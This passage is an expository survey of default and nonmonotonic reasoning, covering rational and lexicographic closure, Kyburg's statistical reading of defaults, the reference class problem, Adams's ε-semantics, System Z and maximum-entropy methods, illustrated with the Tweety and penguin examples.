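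But System P is too weak in another respect. It does not let a reasoner conclude from "birds fly" alone that red birds fly, because the first can be true and the second false in the same model. This happens when the most normal birds fly and are not red, while red birds are less normal and do not fly. Cautious Monotony would help only if the reasoner also accepted that birds are normally red. Every actual bird has some colour, age and location, so System P alone supports few conclusions about a bird once the reasoner knows such details.

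A stronger rule, **Rational Monotony**, helps in some cases: if A |~ C, and A |~ ¬B does not hold, then A ∧ B |~ C. Kraus and colleagues defend it with another party example. They argue that if we expect the party to be great, but not if Peter comes, then we must expect Peter not to come. The rule is more controversial than the others, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker has given a counterexample to it.

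Lehmann and Magidor proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that a relation satisfies System P and Rational Monotony if and only if some *ranked model* defines it. In a ranked model, the states lie on levels, and one state is more normal than another exactly when it is on a lower level.

Even Rational Monotony does not guarantee the conclusion that red birds fly. It requires a reasoner who accepts "birds fly" to accept either that red birds fly or that birds are normally not red, but either one will do. Lehmann and Magidor also proved that the statements true in *all* ranked models of a set of defaults are exactly those that System P derives from the set. To conclude more, the reasoner has to choose one ranked model.

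### Rational closure

Lehmann and Magidor choose the model in which every situation is as normal as the defaults allow. They call the result the *rational closure* of the defaults. For any finite set of defaults, a reasoner can compute it as follows.

1. Replace each default A |~ B with the ordinary conditional A → B. A sentence is *exceptional* if these conditionals together imply that it is false.
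2. Give rank 0 to every sentence that is not exceptional.
3. Keep only the defaults whose "if" part is exceptional, and test the remaining sentences against those alone. Sentences that are no longer exceptional get rank 1. Repeat for rank 2 and so on, until the set of defaults stops shrinking.
4. Accept A |~ B if A has a lower rank than A ∧ ¬B. A sentence that never gets a rank counts as impossible, and anything follows from it.

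Suppose there are four defaults: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. A bird that flies, has wings and is not a penguin satisfies all four, so "bird" gets rank 0. A penguin would have to fly, because it is a bird, and also not fly. This makes "penguin" exceptional, and only the two defaults about penguins remain for the next round. A bird that is a penguin and does not fly satisfies both, so "penguin" gets rank 1. No defaults remain for the third round, so any sentence that is still exceptional but not self-contradictory gets rank 2.

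| Sentence about Tweety | Rank |
|---|---|
| Bird | 0 |
| Red bird | 0 |
| Red bird that does not fly | 1 |
| Penguin | 1 |
| Penguin that flies | 2 |
| Penguin with wings | 1 |
| Penguin without wings | 1 |

"Red bird" has a lower rank than "red bird that does not fly", so the reasoner concludes that red birds fly. The same test leads it to conclude that penguins do not fly. Longer chains of exceptions produce more ranks. If mammals normally do not fly, bats are mammals that normally fly, and baby bats are bats that normally do not fly, then mammals have rank 0, bats rank 1 and baby bats rank 2.

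Lehmann and Magidor ignore colour because we have no information about its influence, so they consider it sensible to assume that it has none. This brings back the older idea that a reasoner may assume anything that nothing contradicts, though she now applies it to relevance rather than to flying. It carries the same risk, because the four defaults do not mention penguin colonies either, so she will conclude that a bird in the middle of a penguin colony flies.

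### The drowning problem

The last two rows of the table have the same rank as "penguin", so the reasoner can conclude neither that penguins have wings nor that they lack them. Only "birds fly" conflicts with what she knows about penguins, but the procedure discards every default of rank 0 when it reaches rank 1, including "birds have wings". A class that is exceptional in one respect therefore inherits nothing from the more general class, which researchers call the *drowning problem*.

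Lehmann and Magidor defend this caution with a different case. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Under rational closure, we conclude nothing about his hair. If we later discover that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that as a default. But if a system had already concluded that Jon is blond, and we then discovered that only half of short Swedes are, we could not remove the conclusion by adding "short Swedes are not blond", because that would be false too. This is a good argument for caution where defaults can only be added. It is less persuasive for whether penguins have wings, since general defaults would be of little use if we had to restate every ordinary feature of birds for penguins, and again for ostriches.

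Others think that whether an exceptional class inherits a property depends on the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Koons's proposal that we should not conclude that penguins have strong forelimb muscles because birds do, since those muscles are causally related to flying. In fact, penguins do have strong forelimb muscles, which they use to swim. A causal connection is therefore a reason to doubt that a property carries over, but not proof that it doesn't.

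### Lexicographic closure

Lehmann's *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* proposed a bolder method, *lexicographic closure*, which Salem Benferhat and colleagues had developed independently. It keeps the ranks and uses them to compare situations by the defaults they violate. A situation violates A |~ B if A is true in it and B is false. The reasoner counts violations at the highest rank first and prefers the situation with fewer. If they tie, she counts at the next rank down. She accepts A |~ B if B is true in all the best situations in which A is true. The method is named after the way a dictionary orders words, by their first letter, then by their second, and so on.

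| If Tweety is a penguin and is | Rank 1 defaults violated | Rank 0 defaults violated |
|---|---|---|
| a bird with wings that does not fly | 0 | 1 |
| a bird without wings that does not fly | 0 | 2 |
| a bird with wings that flies | 1 | 0 |
| not a bird and does not fly | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the best, so we can again conclude that penguins have wings. Rational closure is equivalent to a cruder comparison based only on the highest rank at which a situation violates anything. Under that comparison the first two rows tie, which is why rational closure doesn't conclude that penguins have wings.

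However, the conclusions depend on how the defaults are written. In System P, "birds fly" and "birds have wings" are together equivalent to the single default "birds fly and have wings". But if we use the single default, a penguin that does not fly violates it whether or not it has wings, so the first two rows tie and we again cannot conclude that penguins have wings. Lehmann considers this sensitivity probably a drawback, but unavoidable for this kind of reasoning. Rational closure does not have it, since adding a default that already follows changes nothing.

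Counting also gives every default of the same rank the same weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we expect Anne, Phil and Frank at a party, and then learn that either Frank is absent or both Anne and Phil are. Under lexicographic closure, we conclude that Frank is absent, because that violates one default instead of two. But suppose Frank misses one party in a hundred, Anne and Phil each miss one in three, and their absences are independent. Then, given what we have learned, the chance that Frank is absent is only about 8%.

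In Lehmann's method, one violation at a higher rank outweighs any number at a lower rank, which is also open to dispute. Given that a penguin either flies or has no wings, the method supports the conclusion that it is a wingless bird that does not fly. A rival method based on maximum entropy treats two violations of rank 0 as equal to one of rank 1 in this example, and does not support the conclusion that the penguin is a bird.

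### Who decides what is normal

The definition of a preferential model allows orderings that have nothing to do with normality. Kraus and colleagues mention a reasoner who prefers states in which he is rich to those in which he is poor. With that ordering, he can conclude from "I have bought a lottery ticket" that he has won, and he will obey every rule of System P. The rules make his conclusions coherent but give him no reason to expect them to be true.

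Rational and lexicographic closure remove this freedom by computing the ordering from the defaults. The conclusions then depend on which defaults someone writes and what they mean by them. Lehmann distinguishes two readings of "birds fly". The *prototypical* reading is that typical birds fly, and the *presumptive* reading is that we should presume a bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary. He holds that rational closure is correct for the prototypical reading and that lexicographic closure is meant for the presumptive one.

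The prototypical and presumptive readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that two things are normally true, and we learn that at least one of them is false. On the prototypical reading, the situation is not typical, so neither default applies. On the presumptive reading, we should give up as little as possible and conclude that exactly one is false.

Both readings differ from a claim about frequency. "Lions have manes" is true of the typical male lion, though females and cubs have none. A court presumes a defendant innocent even if most defendants turn out to be guilty. "Swedes are blond", by contrast, is most naturally a claim about how many are. Lehmann and Magidor accept that defaults may come from causal knowledge, conventions of speech or statistics, and suggest that different sources may suit different subjects. But all these defaults have the form A |~ B, and the ranks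 do not show where each one came from.

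## Kyburg's reading: uncertain inference without an uncertainty premise

Some defaults come from statistics, but the form A |~ B omits the figures. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Rochester, compared default reasoning with drawing conclusions from samples and measurements, where the figures are part of the argument.

### Two forms of argument

We can name the two forms of argument that Kyburg takes from Hempel after their conclusions: *qualified* and *categorical*.

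His main example of a qualified argument is the medical test again, with urns in place of patients and a black ball in place of a positive result. Sixty percent of the urns are type I, and the chance of drawing a black ball is 0.9 from these and 0.2 from the rest. Someone draws a black ball, so the probability that the urn is type I is 0.87, the same as for the patient.

This inference is deductive. Kyburg holds that inference is also deductive under other measures of uncertainty, each of which has its own rule for taking in new evidence.

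The picnic is Kyburg's example of a categorical argument. The reasoner could deduce from her premises that the probability of a ruined picnic is at least 0.95, but she concludes outright that the picnic will be a disaster.

| | Qualified argument | Categorical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty premise | The proportions of urns and the chances of a black ball | The probability of rain is 0.95 |
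| Other premise | The ball is black | Rain would ruin the picnic |
| Step | Deductive | Can fail (0.95) |
| Conclusion | The probability that the urn is of type I is 0.87 | The picnic will be a disaster |

Qualified arguments supply the probabilities people need to weigh each possible outcome when deciding what to do. Categorical arguments establish the statements that people use as premises.

### Why a forecast needs both

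Suppose two people deciding whether to hold the picnic accept a theory that gives the probability of rain for each level of air pressure. To use the theory, they need the actual pressure, but they have only a barometer reading, which could be wrong. They first have to conclude from the reading that the pressure has a certain value. That argument is categorical, and its conclusion becomes a premise of the qualified argument about rain. They could instead try to include the barometer's errors in the probability of rain, though philosophers disagree about whether people could do without categorical arguments altogether.

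Kyburg (1989), in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, works through a similar step for a distance measurement. The method's errors are roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the surveyor is willing to ignore errors of more than three standard deviations. She gets a reading of 23.40 and concludes that the distance is between 23.25 and 23.55. Then she takes a second reading, 23.50. The average of two readings is more accurate than either alone, so she now concludes that the distance is within 0.15/√2 of 23.45, or between about 23.34 and 23.56. If she had already known for certain that the distance was 23.00, she would have kept that figure whatever the readings.

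An engineer can design a bridge to span a measured distance without carrying a probability through every calculation. Her conclusions, like "Tweety flies", are categorical and open to withdrawal, but anyone who doubts them can look up the standard deviation of the measurement and the number of standard deviations she allowed.

Kyburg describes this with two bodies of knowledge. The *evidential corpus* contains what nobody expects to question in the present context, such as the readings and the error distribution. The *practical corpus* contains every statement whose probability, given the evidential corpus, exceeds a chosen level. Decisions rest on probabilities calculated from the practical corpus. For example, an insurer may accept that a certain proportion of patients with particular symptoms survive for five years, and then use that proportion to set one such patient's premium.

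The insurer's figure comes from a sample of patients, so a categorical argument has supplied an uncertainty premise, just as one supplied the factual premise about the barometer. Kyburg, in *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, describes this in older statistical terms. *Direct inference* goes from a population to a sample, and *inverse inference* goes from a sample to a population. Direct inference looked unproblematic, but it needs general premises, and establishing those seemed to require inverse inference.

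### What a default leaves to agreement

Kyburg deals with nonmonotonic logic in one short paragraph. He suggests that its various forms govern categorical arguments but generally lack an uncertainty premise, "leaving much about which agreement is needed implicit". Elsewhere he mentions the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, who estimated the reliability of a default from statistics and had to introduce a parameter he called "gullibility".

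Tan (1997), in *Is default logic a reinvention of inductive-statistical reasoning?*, also finds a "striking resemblance" between default logic and the statistical reasoning that Hempel studied. Teng (1997), in *Sequential Thresholds*, classes default logic, circumscription and autoepistemic logic as uncertain inference. Autoepistemic logic fits less well than the other two, because once Moore's man has reported that he has no belief that he has an older brother, he deduces his conclusion.

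Kyburg's other work suggests four matters that need agreement, though he does not list them: how much support a conclusion needs, how often a rule may lead to error, what evidence there is for the rule, and which class of cases the evidence should describe. He and the computer scientist Choh Man Teng explicitly say that defaults need evidence and that their users need an agreed tolerance for error. Kyburg also applies his views on classes of cases to the Tweety example. The distinction between support and error rates comes from his remarks on statistical tests, and extending it to default logic is an inference.

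Kyburg argues in *Probabilistic Inference* that the level of support needed to accept a conclusion depends on what is at stake. If nobody will have to risk more than 10 to gain 1, a probability above about 0.9 leads to the same choices as certainty. The level of acceptance also limits how people may use the conclusion. Kyburg thinks it makes no sense to bet at 1000 to 1 on the strength of a statistical statement accepted at a level of only 0.99.

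A forecast of rain at 0.95 may therefore be good enough for cancelling a picnic but not for leaving a crop unwatered. Suppose the crop will die without water and is worth fifty times what watering costs. A farmer who relies on the rain saves the cost of watering but takes a 5% chance of losing fifty times as much. His average loss is two and a half times what he saves, so he should water the crop. Yet both the farmer and the picnickers could conclude from "normally, a forecast like this means rain" that it will rain.

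A test's error rate can differ greatly from the probability that its result is wrong. Wheeler (2002), in *Statistical Defaults and Paraconsistency*, uses an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she identifies all five cups she tries correctly. Someone guessing would do this about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A tester who tolerates that error rate concludes that she has the ability.

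The 3% is the share of guessers who pass, not the probability that this woman was guessing. Suppose that only one in a thousand people who claim the ability really has it. Out of a thousand claimants, about 31 guessers will pass, along with the one who can taste the difference, so about 97% of those who pass will be guessers. Kyburg notes that statisticians consider it very bad form to turn a test's error rate into a probability about a particular result, though he concedes that it is hard to know what else to think. Two people could agree to use only defaults that are "95% reliable" while one means that the default has a 5% error rate and the other means that a particular conclusion drawn from it has a 95% probability of being true.

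Reiter's logic places no limit on which defaults a reasoner may adopt. In *Evaluating Defaults*, Kyburg and Teng give the example of a rule that lets us conclude that a fish can talk if we can consistently suppose that it is a mackerel. Nobody has proposed this rule, because everyone knows that fish don't talk, but that knowledge is not part of the logic. They complain that researchers pick defaults that seem intuitively right, find that they have odd consequences, and adjust them until the consequences look right too. This method requires researchers to know the answers before they start. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* raises a related worry, that researchers judge whole systems of default reasoning mostly by whether they solve particular examples correctly.

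Kyburg and Teng acknowledge that some researchers would reject the demand for evidence because they want only to describe how people reason. Some defaults also do not rest on frequencies. A court that presumes a defendant innocent is not estimating how many defendants are innocent, and someone solving McCarthy's river puzzle is not thinking of a population of puzzles. Kyburg thinks hypothetical frequencies can probably account for judgments of what is typical where actual frequencies do not, but he does not argue for this. His reading is most convincing for defaults about matters of fact, such as those about birds, Swedes and loaded guns. But even the court has to consider error, since the presumption of innocence reflects a judgment about how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

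### The reference class problem

To apply statistics to an individual case, a reasoner has to treat it as a member of some class. But every individual belongs to many classes, whose statistics can differ. Choosing the right class is the *reference class problem*. It arises even for the urns, where Kyburg admits to "a minor bit of legerdemain" in applying general figures to a particular urn and ball.

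Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, showed that the problem is serious because two arguments of the same form can both have true premises and reach opposite conclusions. John Jones has a streptococcus infection and receives penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly. But Jones's case also belongs to the class consisting of his own case and all the rare cases in which penicillin did not bring a quick recovery. Almost every case in this class lacks a quick recovery, so by the same form of argument, Jones is almost certain *not* to recover quickly.

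Hempel argues that the definition of the new class doesn't have to mention Jones by name, so the class can't be dismissed as artificial on that ground. The definition can instead describe him by his exact height, age, weight, blood pressure and so on. Almost no one else fits the description, so a class that combines everyone who fits it with everyone whom penicillin failed to cure gives the same result.

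This cannot happen in deductive logic. If all sodium salts turn a flame yellow and this crystal is a sodium salt, it cannot also belong to a class of things that never turn a flame yellow. In a statistical argument, the reasoner needs true premises and also grounds for using one class rather than another.

The problem also arises with ordinary classes. The reasoner who concluded that Tweety flies went on to conclude that Tweety's pen needs a roof. Most birds can fly, but many birds kept in pens are chickens, which can barely fly. If she knows that Tweety will live in a pen, perhaps she should use the figures for birds in pens, but she can't determine that from the default "birds fly".

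The usual advice is to prefer the narrower class. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, finds this plausible but observes that its advocates, going back to John Venn in 1866, have taken little care to argue for it, probably because it seems so plausible. A practical drawback is that narrower classes have fewer cases to learn from, and a class containing only Tweety yields no statistics until someone has seen whether Tweety flies.

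Kyburg therefore combines the preference for narrower classes with a preference for precise information. Kyburg and Teng illustrate this with red birds. Suppose that between 95% and 99% of birds fly. We have seen few red birds, so we know only that between 50% and 100% of them fly. The first range lies inside the second, so the two do not conflict, and we may use the more precise one to conclude that a particular red bird flies. But if we discover that between 50% and 90% of red birds fly, the ranges conflict. We must then use the figures for red birds, which are too low to support any conclusion about whether that bird flies.

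Rational closure also lets a reasoner conclude that red birds fly, but only because no default mentions their colour. Kyburg and Teng's method gives her a better reason, because it lets her say what she knows about red birds and what discovery would change her mind.

The form of the defaults cannot settle the choice of class. Kyburg and Teng compare two pairs of defaults:

- Birds normally fly, and penguins normally do not.
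- Birds normally fly, and animals normally do not.

If Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, we prefer the second default of the first pair, the one about penguins. If we know only that Tweety is a bird and an animal, we prefer the first default of the second pair, the one about birds. The two pairs have the same form, and Reiter's logic gives two extensions for each. Preferring the default about the more specific class gives the right answer in both cases, but it doesn't help with an adult student. Adults normally have jobs and students normally do not. Someone with access to statistics could look up how many adult students have jobs.

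Without such figures, Kyburg's reasoner may have to stay undecided. If she knows that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, but has statistics only for each group separately, she is not practically certain of anything about his attitude to war. Kyburg adds that in most contexts he would not be practically certain that a random Quaker was a pacifist or that a random bird could fly, and that he would want to know the odds before betting on either.

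### Statistical inference as default reasoning

One way to restore the missing uncertainty premise is to start with inferences that already have one. Kyburg and Teng (1999) propose in *Statistical Inference as Default Reasoning* that common statistical inferences have the structure of Reiter's default rules. The prerequisite is what the sample shows, the justification is that the sample is not misleading, and the conclusion is what the statistical method supports.

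Consider a large barrel of shelled walnuts, some of them broken. We take out 400 and find that 80, or 20%, are broken. Whatever the true proportion in the barrel, at least 95% of all possible samples of 400 will come within five percentage points of it. If ours is one of them, between 15% and 25% of the walnuts in the barrel are broken. Statisticians call this range a *95% confidence interval*. As a default, the inference is

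20% of a sample of 400 are broken : the sample is not biased / 15% to 25% of all the walnuts are broken

The statement about 95% of samples is the uncertainty premise. It is a mathematical fact, so it is not in doubt. Our sample may not be one of the 95%, but we assume that it is unless we know of something wrong with the sample.

Suppose we then learn that all 400 walnuts came from the bottom of the barrel, where broken pieces settle. We have to withdraw the conclusion, although the sample still contains 80 broken walnuts and the mathematics has not changed. Wheeler, who uses the barrel to explain the proposal, points out that we often withdraw such a conclusion because something undermines our confidence in the sample, even without proof of bias. In the tea test, for instance, we might learn that the cups with milk in first were a slightly different colour. The woman may still have relied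 on taste, but five correct answers are no longer a good reason to think so.

Kyburg and Teng argue that random sampling, the protection against bias that textbooks recommend, is not enough, because a random draw may happen to take only walnuts from the bottom of the barrel. If we know that it did, we should disregard the sample however we chose it. Wheeler adds that truly random sampling is often impractical or impossible, so people accept a sample because they have looked for bias and found none. As with McCarthy's boat, the difficulty is that the default rule applies equally to someone who never looked for bias, since that person has found none either.

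Wheeler also notes that Reiter's rules do not control error. The walnut rule would have the same form if its range were 19% to 21%, though far fewer than 95% of samples come that close to the true proportion. Writing a statistical inference as a default shows that the two share a structure, but someone still has to attach the 95% to the rule.

### Building defaults from statistics

Kyburg and Teng also work in the other direction, from known statistics to the defaults those statistics justify. They require a default's conclusion to be true in a high proportion of the relevant models, rather than in every model of the premises, as deductive validity does. Let K be the reasoner's general knowledge, E her evidence about the particular case, and δ the error she will tolerate. A default is *δ-valid* if, for every E consistent with K and to which the default applies, its conclusion is false in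 at most a proportion δ of the models of E and K together.

Suppose that δ is 0.05, that there are 100 birds in the world, and that 96 of them fly. The reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird, so "Tweety" could be the name of any of the 100. "Tweety flies" is false in four of these 100 cases, which is less than 5%, so the default "birds fly" is δ-valid. It would not be δ-valid if δ were 0.01. Kyburg and Teng consider only models with the same finite set of individuals, so that the proportions are well defined.

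The calculation treats every bird as equally eligible to be Tweety. That is reasonable if the reasoner knows nothing else, but it is an assumption about how to count models and does not follow from the statistics.

To find all the defaults that K justifies, the reasoner

1. writes a candidate default for each class for which K contains statistics;
2. adds an exception to a candidate wherever the statistics for another class should override it; and
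3. discards every candidate whose statistics allow an error rate above δ.

If almost no penguins fly, for example, the second step turns the default about birds into

bird(x) : flies(x), ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

The reasoner may now conclude that a bird flies if she does not know that it is a penguin and does not know that it cannot fly. The statistics determine which exceptions the rule needs, whereas in older systems a designer adds them by hand after noticing a wrong answer. But each rule's error rate applies to that rule alone, and a reasoner who combines several conclusions may run a larger risk of error.

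Kyburg and Teng defend using defaults even when someone could reason directly from the statistics, because defaults are a shorter and clearer summary of the data, and a reasoner can work them out once and reuse them for many cases. But the summary leaves out the figures. A default that K justifies at a δ of 0.05 has the same form as one a designer made up, so a user can tell them apart only if she also has a record of K and δ.

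## Reading defaults as very high probabilities

Kyburg and Teng's defaults have a fixed tolerance for error. The philosopher Ernest Adams and the computer scientist Judea Pearl instead take "birds fly" to mean that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is as close to 1 as anyone likes. Adams developed the logic in the 1970s as an account of conditional sentences, and Pearl applied it to defaults in the late 1980s.

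A conditional probability resembles a default in that it depends on everything the reasoner knows. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, explain that "if x is A, then plausibly x is B" means that a reasoner should tentatively conclude B if A is all she knows about x, not that she should add B to her database whenever she finds A there. Similarly, the probability that a bird flies no longer applies once she learns that the bird is a penguin.

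### Why "more likely than not" fails

A simpler proposal is to read A |~ B as "given A, B is more likely than not", or P(B | A) > 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this reading violates Cut. Suppose 3/4 of vegans are environmentalists, and 2/3 of vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil. Cut then implies that most vegans avoid palm oil. But out of 12 vegans, nine are environmentalists, and six of those avoid it. If the three who are not environmentalists all use palm oil, only six of the 12 avoid it, which is not more than half.

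Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, give probabilities that violate two more rules of System P. We can recast their example as a party where Ann and Bob both come with probability 0.2, only Ann comes with probability 0.4, and only Bob comes with probability 0.4. Each of them is more likely than not to come, at 0.6, but the probability that both come is only 0.2, so And fails. Cautious Monotony also fails, because learning that Bob has come, as expected, lowers the probability that Ann comes to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

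Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996) point out in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* that raising the probability threshold from 1/2 to a higher fixed value does not help.

### Adams's definition

Adams avoids choosing a level. On his definition, a set of defaults entails A |~ B if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that P(B | A) ≥ 1 − ε whenever P(D | C) ≥ 1 − δ for every default C |~ D in the set.

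P can be any probability distribution in which the "if" parts of all these defaults have a probability above zero. The defaults entail the conclusion if, for any limit ε on the risk of error in the conclusion, however small, there is a limit δ on the risk in the premises that guarantees the conclusion stays within ε.

She can do this for Cut, where the premises are A |~ B and A ∧ B |~ C and the conclusion is A |~ C. The probability of C given A is at least P(B | A) × P(C | A ∧ B), so if both premises have a probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a probability of at least (1 − δ)², which is more than 1 − 2δ. She can therefore set δ to ε/2.

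She cannot do this for the step from "birds fly" to "penguins fly". However small a δ she chooses, penguins could make up less than δ of all birds and all be flightless. The probability that a bird flies could then exceed 1 − δ even though the probability that a penguin flies is zero.

The definition also lets a reasoner check whether a set of defaults makes sense. Adams calls a set *consistent* if, for every ε, some distribution gives all its defaults a probability of at least 1 − ε. "Birds fly" and "birds do not fly" are inconsistent, because their probabilities add up to 1 and cannot both be high. Bacchus and colleagues contrast this with Reiter's default logic, in which a reasoner can adopt both rules without contradiction.

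Gilio notes in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* that a consistent set of defaults entails A |~ B exactly when adding A |~ ¬B would make the set inconsistent. For example, suppose "birds are normally penguins" is added to the defaults "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". Nearly all birds would then be penguins, so nearly all birds would be unable to fly, which contradicts the first default. The original three defaults therefore entail that birds are normally not penguins.

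Pearl's version of this theory is called *ε-semantics*. It yields exactly the conclusions of System P, a result that Friedman and Halpern credit to the computer scientist Hector Geffner. Pearl found it remarkable that two such different interpretations, one about normal situations and one about probabilities, agree completely.

Adams's premise about uncertainty is unusual because it contains no number. Any actual default, such as the one about birds, has a particular probability, but a reasoner cannot work out from the definition how reliable her conclusion is at that probability.

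### What the rules guarantee at ordinary levels

Gilio calculated how low the probability of a conclusion can be, given the probabilities of its premises. Suppose the two premises of a rule have probabilities of at least 1 − ε₁ and 1 − ε₂. For Cautious Monotony, ε₁ belongs to A |~ C, the default whose conclusion the rule preserves.

| Rule | Largest possible error in the conclusion | Guarantee from two premises at 0.95 |
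|---|---|---|
| And | ε₁ + ε₂ | 0.90 |
| Cut | ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂ | 0.903 |
| Or | (ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂) / (1 − ε₁ε₂) | 0.905 |
| Cautious Monotony | ε₁ / (1 − ε₂) | 0.947 |

The conclusion can be as improbable as these bounds allow. With And, this happens when the exceptions do not overlap. If Ann misses five parties in a hundred and Bob misses five others, both attend only 90. With Or, it happens when the successes overlap and the exceptions do not. Suppose three people play both piano and violin and can read music, while two play only piano, two play only violin, and none of these four can read music. Then three of the five pianists can read music, and so can three of the five violinists, but only three of all seven people can.

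The guaranteed probability falls quickly as premises accumulate. If ten conclusions each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true may be as low as 0.5, and with twenty it may be zero. The actual probability depends on how the errors are related. For ten conclusions, it is about 0.6 if the errors are independent and 0.95 if the conclusions always fail together. To guarantee a probability of 0.95 that all ten are true, however the errors are related, each would need a probability of 0.995. Adams's definition allows this because δ may depend on the number of defaults, but a reasoner cannot make real defaults more probable when her argument needs more of them.

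Gilio also follows a longer argument about a party, adapted from earlier work on System P. Its premises include the following:

- If Linda comes, the party will be great (at least 0.95).
- If Linda comes, Steve will come (at least 0.8).
- If Linda and Steve both come, the party will not be noisy (at least 0.9).
- If the party is not noisy, it will not be great (at least 0.8).

If Linda comes, the Cut rule gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, that the party is quiet. The And rule then gives a probability of at least 0.67 that it is both quiet and great. Quiet parties are normally not great, so System P lets us conclude that Linda will not come. But when Gilio carries the bounds through the remaining steps, they guarantee a probability of only 0.47 for that conclusion, less than an even chance.

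The low figure partly reflects the method of calculation. Since at most 20% of quiet parties are great, at most 20% of all parties are both quiet and great. At least 67% of the parties Linda attends are both, so she can attend at most 0.2/0.67, or about 30%, of all parties. The probability that she stays away is therefore at least about 0.7. Gilio's bound for each rule is exact, but applying the rules one after another can give a weaker bound than the premises support.

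### Ranks and System Z

Since ε-semantics agrees with System P, it is also too weak to let a reasoner conclude from "birds fly" that red birds fly. Red birds could be a tiny share of all birds, as penguins are, and all of them could be flightless. In 1990 Pearl proposed a stronger system, *System Z*, which chooses one way of ranking situations by how surprising they are.

A *ranking function* gives each situation a whole number, or infinity if the situation is impossible. The idea goes back to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, and Friedman and Halpern describe the numbers as degrees of surprise. At least one situation must have rank 0, which means it is unsurprising. A proposition has the rank of its least surprising situation. A |~ B holds if A ∧ B has a lower rank than A ∧ ¬B, or if A is impossible.

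According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, System Z is equivalent to rational closure, which Lehmann and Magidor developed independently. System Z ranks the defaults by the same repeated test, so "birds fly" and "birds have wings" again get rank 0, and the two defaults about penguins rank 1. A situation that violates no default has rank 0. Any other situation ranks one above the highest-ranked default it violates, so a penguin that does not fly has rank 1, and one that flies has rank 2.

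We can turn these ranks back into probabilities by giving a situation of rank n a probability of roughly εⁿ, where ε is tiny. A penguin then has a probability of about ε and a flying penguin about ε², so the probability that a penguin flies is about ε²/ε = ε. A red bird has rank 0 and a red bird that does not fly has rank 1, so a red bird almost certainly flies.

Like rational closure, System Z has the drowning problem, since penguins with wings and penguins without them both have a probability of about ε.

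### Probabilities that take big steps

The rules of System P can also hold when the probabilities are nowhere near 1. Salem Benferhat and colleagues showed this in 1999 with *big-stepped* distributions, in which each situation is more probable than all the less probable ones put together. For example:

| Tweety is | Probability |
|---|---|
| a bird that flies and is not a penguin | 0.60 |
| a bird that does not fly and is not a penguin | 0.30 |
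| a penguin that does not fly | 0.08 |
| a penguin that flies | 0.02 |

Here 0.60 is more than 0.40, 0.30 is more than 0.10, and 0.08 is more than 0.02. With such a distribution, we can read A |~ B as "if A, then B is more likely than not" after all. The most probable situation in which A is true is always more probable than all the others combined, so B is more likely than not given A exactly when B is true in that situation. The probability that Tweety flies is 0.62. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that Tweety doesn't fly is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8.

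The And rule now holds, because any two conclusions that are each more likely than not must both be true in the leading situation. The probabilities for Ann and Bob had no leading situation.

However, few sets of real possibilities have such probabilities; the six faces of a fair die, for example, do not. The property also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we add the result of a fair coin toss to the description of each situation, the first row splits into two situations of 0.30 each, and neither is more probable than all the others combined. The distribution is then no longer big-stepped, even though the coin has nothing to do with Tweety.

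### Filling in the missing probabilities

A small set of defaults is compatible with many probability distributions. Adams accepts only conclusions that hold in all of them, so he can't conclude from "birds fly" that red birds fly. To conclude more, a reasoner has to add information that the defaults don't contain.

One method chooses the distribution with *maximum entropy*. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all situations. It is highest when all situations are equally probable, so the method keeps the probabilities as even as the defaults allow. Because "birds fly" does not mention colour, the chosen distribution makes a bird's colour independent of whether it flies.

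Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Pearl adapted this method to ε-semantics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, each default has a weight, more specific defaults have greater weights, and a situation's rank is the sum of the weights of the defaults it violates. In the penguin example, the two defaults about birds have weight 1 and the two about penguins have weight 2. A penguin that has wings but does not fly violates one default of weight 1, so its probability is about ε. A penguin that neither has wings nor flies violates both defaults of weight 1, so its probability is about ε². The reasoner can therefore conclude that penguins have wings, which System Z did not allow.

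Bacchus and colleagues propose the *random-worlds method*, which starts by counting possibilities. They read "birds fly" as a statistical statement that the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1, and they can combine it with figures such as "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis". To find how strongly a reasoner should believe a statement φ, given everything she knows (KB):

1. Suppose that the world contains N individuals, and list every way of assigning properties and relations to them. Each way is a possible world.
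2. Treat all these worlds as equally probable, and discard those in which KB is false. "Approximately" means within some small tolerance τ.
3. Find the proportion of the remaining worlds in which φ is true:

   Pr(φ | KB) = (number of worlds where φ and KB are true) / (number of worlds where KB is true)

4. Find the limit of this proportion as N grows without bound, and then as τ shrinks to zero.

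Suppose a reasoner knows that almost all birds fly and that Tweety is a red bird. Each way of choosing which birds fly can be combined with the same number of colourings in which Tweety is red. Learning Tweety's colour therefore leaves the probability that Tweety flies at 1 in the limit. Similarly, a patient with jaundice has hepatitis with a probability of 0.8, whether or not we know that the patient is tall.

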